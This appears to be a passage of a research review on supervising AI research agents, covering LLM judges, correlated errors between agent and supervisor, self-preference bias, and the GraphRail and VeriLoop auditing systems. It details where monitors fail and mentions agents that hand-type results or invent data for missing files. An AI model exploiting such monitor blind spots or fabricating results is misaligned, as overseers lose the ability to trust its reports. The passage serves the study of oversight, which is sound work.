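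The rates don't directly measure how many defects a supervisor would catch. A judge that gave both versions 4 out of 5 counted as a failure, even if it would have named the defect when asked for a list. But a judge whose scores vary at random will sometimes favour the original by luck, and the published rates don't include how often a judge preferred the defective version. Stronger models have also come out since the test.

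### Checking one step at a time

Judges did better when they scored a single step, with the earlier steps as context, instead of the whole trajectory. GPT-5.4's detection rate for reasoning defects rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. Scoring reports passage by passage brought similar gains. But some defects, such as a gradual drift from the topic, were easier to notice in the whole text, so a supervisor that checked only single steps could miss them.

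This comparison is also generous to step-by-step checking, because the judge apparently had to score only the step that differed. A supervisor has to check every step, and most of them will be sound. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how misleading a detection rate can be without a matching test on sound work. Mohammadi planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk and measured

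discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on their type. But these faults did not change the reply, so the judge saw the same text for faulty and clean runs and could not tell them apart. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 clean runs. A support desk with fixed rules is an easy case, though, because every step has a known right answer, which is true of few steps in web research.

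### What an auditor cannot find without new evidence

Even an auditor with good judgement depends on the evidence available to it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, mostly sentences in which they had inserted an error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. They then audited an agent's verdicts, comparing its reasons with their own and changing their answer if the agent's reasons were stronger.

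The counts below cover the first audit and follow from the published percentages for 143 hidden claims.

| Expert alone | Agent | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts usually ended up with the right answer when only one of the two sides was right, but the audit never helped when both were wrong. Their accuracy rose from 80.4% after this round to 90.9% after two more, in which they audited stronger agents. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the better evidence those agents supplied, though the experts were also seeing the same claims again.

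A weaker agent auditing a stronger one did about as well as the stronger agent auditing the weaker one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. They describe the auditor's role as consolidating what others have found. Only further searching can add to those findings, and they assign that work to verifiers.

A research supervisor can settle some conflicts by reading the agent's memory carefully, but doing so cannot reveal a fact that no search has returned.

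### When the supervisor makes the same mistakes

A supervisor on the same backbone as the agent may accept a false claim for the same reason the agent did. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the risk as a formula. Let *p*₁ be the share of false claims that the agent accepts, *p*₂ the share that the supervisor accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

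*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If a research agent and its supervisor each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do. Using a supervisor from another model family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the figure to 8.2%. Halving the supervisor's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 would reduce it to 6.3%, so in this example a more accurate supervisor helps more than one from a different model family.

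The correlations in the example are averages within and across model families, from a study in which Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same fixed claims. They measured these correlations by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families than within them. Relying on the models' written answers was riskier. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair both accepted were false. Errors could overlap more when one model checks text that the other has written, but the study did not test this.

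Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "Berg took over before September 2023" and "Berg did not take over before September 2023". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. This check proved that at least 2% to 11% of the accepted claims on those three datasets were false, but it misses errors where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

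Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas with independent errors this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. Parallel forecasting runs have the same weakness, even when the models come from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three model families. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote did worse than the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

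### Does a different reviewer find more?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all 30 pieces. Starting a new session made little difference to Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the same session and 28.6% in a new one. GPT-5.4, with the same instructions as Claude in the new session, scored 32.1%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

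The two models found partly different errors. One review by each model found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because the answer key was in Korean and the scoring program partly matched keywords, while 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English.

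A different model can bring errors of its own. Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own training, and in most of these the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A research supervisor could likewise tell the agent to remove a true finding about a recent event because the event happened after the supervisor's training data ended.

### Preference for its own work

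Epoch AI's observation that models prefer their own output to better human work has support from more controlled tests. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared rankings of the same answer:

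self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Hiding the models' names does not solve this, since the gap was slightly smaller when the names were shown. However, there was no correct ranking to compare against, so the other seven judges may sometimes have been wrong instead.

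*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether judges favour their own output, using criteria that a program can check. It measures how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it. On programming problems, eight of twelve judges made this mistake significantly more often with their own output than with that of unrelated models. GPT-5 made it 20 times as often with its own output. On a test of following instructions, the bias was clear for only two judges. Using a panel of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

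Some of this bias may come from a lack of ability rather than favouritism. A model tends to fail on problems it finds hard, and it will also find answers to those problems hard to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore argues for comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats a wrong answer from an equally capable model. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for difficulty. Either way, a supervisor is likely to miss the mistakes of an agent that runs on the same model. Written requirements leave the supervisor less to judge, but these results show that they don't make it impartial.

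### GraphRail: comparing claims piece by piece

A system can rely less on the auditor's judgement if a model extracts the claims and a program compares them. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) describes GraphRail, which turns the question, the retrieved documents and the agent's reasoning into short three-part statements, such as "Orrin Ferries – majority owner – Maren Holdings". In statements taken from the question, a placeholder stands for the unknown answer.

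For each requirement, the program looks for a matching statement in the documents and another in the reasoning. It measures how similar the known parts are in meaning, and uses the lowest of these scores:

match = min(similarity of each known part)

The match counts if this is at least 0.60, so a perfect match on the company's name can't make up for a mismatch on what the statement says about the company. The program then assigns one of six states, each with fixed feedback for the agent. For the owner of Orrin Ferries, the states would look like this.

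| State | Retrieved documents | Agent's reasoning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Name Maren Holdings | Names another owner | Reconsider the claim |
| Unsupported | Name no owner | Names Maren Holdings | Reconsider the claim |
| Grounded | Name Maren Holdings | Names Maren Holdings | None |
| Unused | Name Maren Holdings | Leaves ownership out | Use the evidence |
| Open | Name no owner | Raises ownership but names no owner | Search |
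| Missing | Name no owner | Leaves ownership out | Search |

These states separate problems that need a search from those that need a second look at the evidence.

Jeon and colleagues tested GraphRail on finished runs that people had checked for errors. With one of its extraction models, it caught 96.0% of the faulty runs by the agent Search-R1 on HotpotQA, while GPT-4.1-mini, used as an ordinary judge, caught 56.2%. But the published rates also imply that GraphRail flagged about 190 of the 226 sound runs, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged only 32. On these figures, a flag from GraphRail is a poor sign that a run is faulty. The paper's preferred score, F₆, gives so much weight to missed errors that flagging every run would earn 97.8%, more than GraphRail's 94.3%.

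The auditor's feedback during a run had mixed effects. The table shows the percentage of 500 questions each agent answered exactly right, without and with feedback, using the same extraction model.

| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 56.6 → 57.4 | 38.8 → 45.8 | 11.2 → 14.6 |
| ReSearch | 56.4 → 59.6 | 49.4 → 53.6 | 19.4 → 17.6 |
| ReAct | 42.0 → 39.0 | 42.8 → 39.8 | 7.6 → 10.0 |

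Search-R1 gained seven points, the only large gain. Jeon and colleagues suggest that ReAct's rigid format leaves it less room to act on feedback. They did not test generic feedback, so some of the gains could come from asking the agent to reconsider.

The comparison also has gaps that better matching would not close. None of the six states covers two documents that contradict each other. A three-part statement has no separate place for a date, so an ordinary change of chief executive could look like a conflict. "Grounded" means only that the reasoning agrees with a retrieved document.

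### VeriLoop: fixed checks before a second model

*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses only ordinary code for its first check. The system audits agents that write programs, run experiments and report the results. Code traces the report's decimal figures back to the experiment logs and catches any switch between plus and minus. It also scans the agent's programs for suspicious patterns, such as results typed in by hand or invented data that replaces a missing file. A second model then reads the same files but cannot change them.

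The test used 16 projects, seven of them defective, and each model audited every project three times. The table counts a project as blocked if most of the audits blocked it.

| Auditor | Defective projects blocked | Sound projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | 5 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku | 7 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Codex | 7 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Fixed checks and Codex | 7 of 7 | 2 of 9 |

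The fixed checks require no model calls, but in this sample they caught nothing that Codex missed and added two false alarms. One of their five catches was accidental. The project's actual mistake was a wrong total, but the checks blocked it for its converted units and would have done so even after someone had corrected the total. Yang and colleagues suggest blocking a project outright only for problems in the code, and passing the warnings about numbers to the second model as evidence.

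The fixed checks missed two defects that could only be detected by understanding the work. In one project, a program divided by the wrong sample size, so the log contained a wrong result, which the report copied accurately. In the other, the report drew a conclusion that its correct figures did not support. Claude Sonnet missed the wrong sample size in every audit.

Haiku and Codex showed no self-preference here, although each had written half of the projects. Each caught the one defect that had arisen naturally in its own work, but that is only two cases, and Yang and colleagues had planted the other five defects. They had also already seen these 16 projects when they finished writing the fixed checks, and they relabelled one project as sound after an audit. On 18 new projects, the checks wrongly flagged 2 of 289 figures. None of those projects was defective, so the researchers could not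 measure how many new defects the checks would catch.

Similar code could help a web research agent catch errors that can't be seen in its notes alone. If the agent copied the wrong year for Ana Lind's appointment, a program could search the saved company announcement for that year and fail to find it. This check would require no judgement, but it could not tell whether a year that does appear on the page is the year of the appointment or of something else.

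### When the source is wrong

GraphRail and VeriLoop's fixed checks both compare the agent's claims with material it has already collected. If a trade website wrongly describes Lind as chief executive in September 2023 and the agent copies the error, the claim passes. The second model might flag the claim as doubtful, but it could not confirm the error without another source.

An auditor that searches for evidence itself is more likely to judge claims correctly. Huang and colleagues' DeepFact-Eval reads the report for context, searches for relevant documents beyond those the report cites, and asks follow-up questions about details missing from each document's summary. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. With GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of claims correctly, compared with 69.1% for the best general research agent on the same model. A larger search budget did not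 improve that agent, so the follow-up questions probably matter more than the number of searches. The comparison may overstate DeepFact-Eval's advantage, because experts had settled many of the benchmark's labels while auditing DeepFact-Eval's verdicts.

This kind of audit costs about $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%. A supervisor could save the full check for the few claims the answer depends on. Huang and colleagues note that this kind of verifier can still only consult what people have already written, so it cannot settle a claim that published sources don't address or disagree on.
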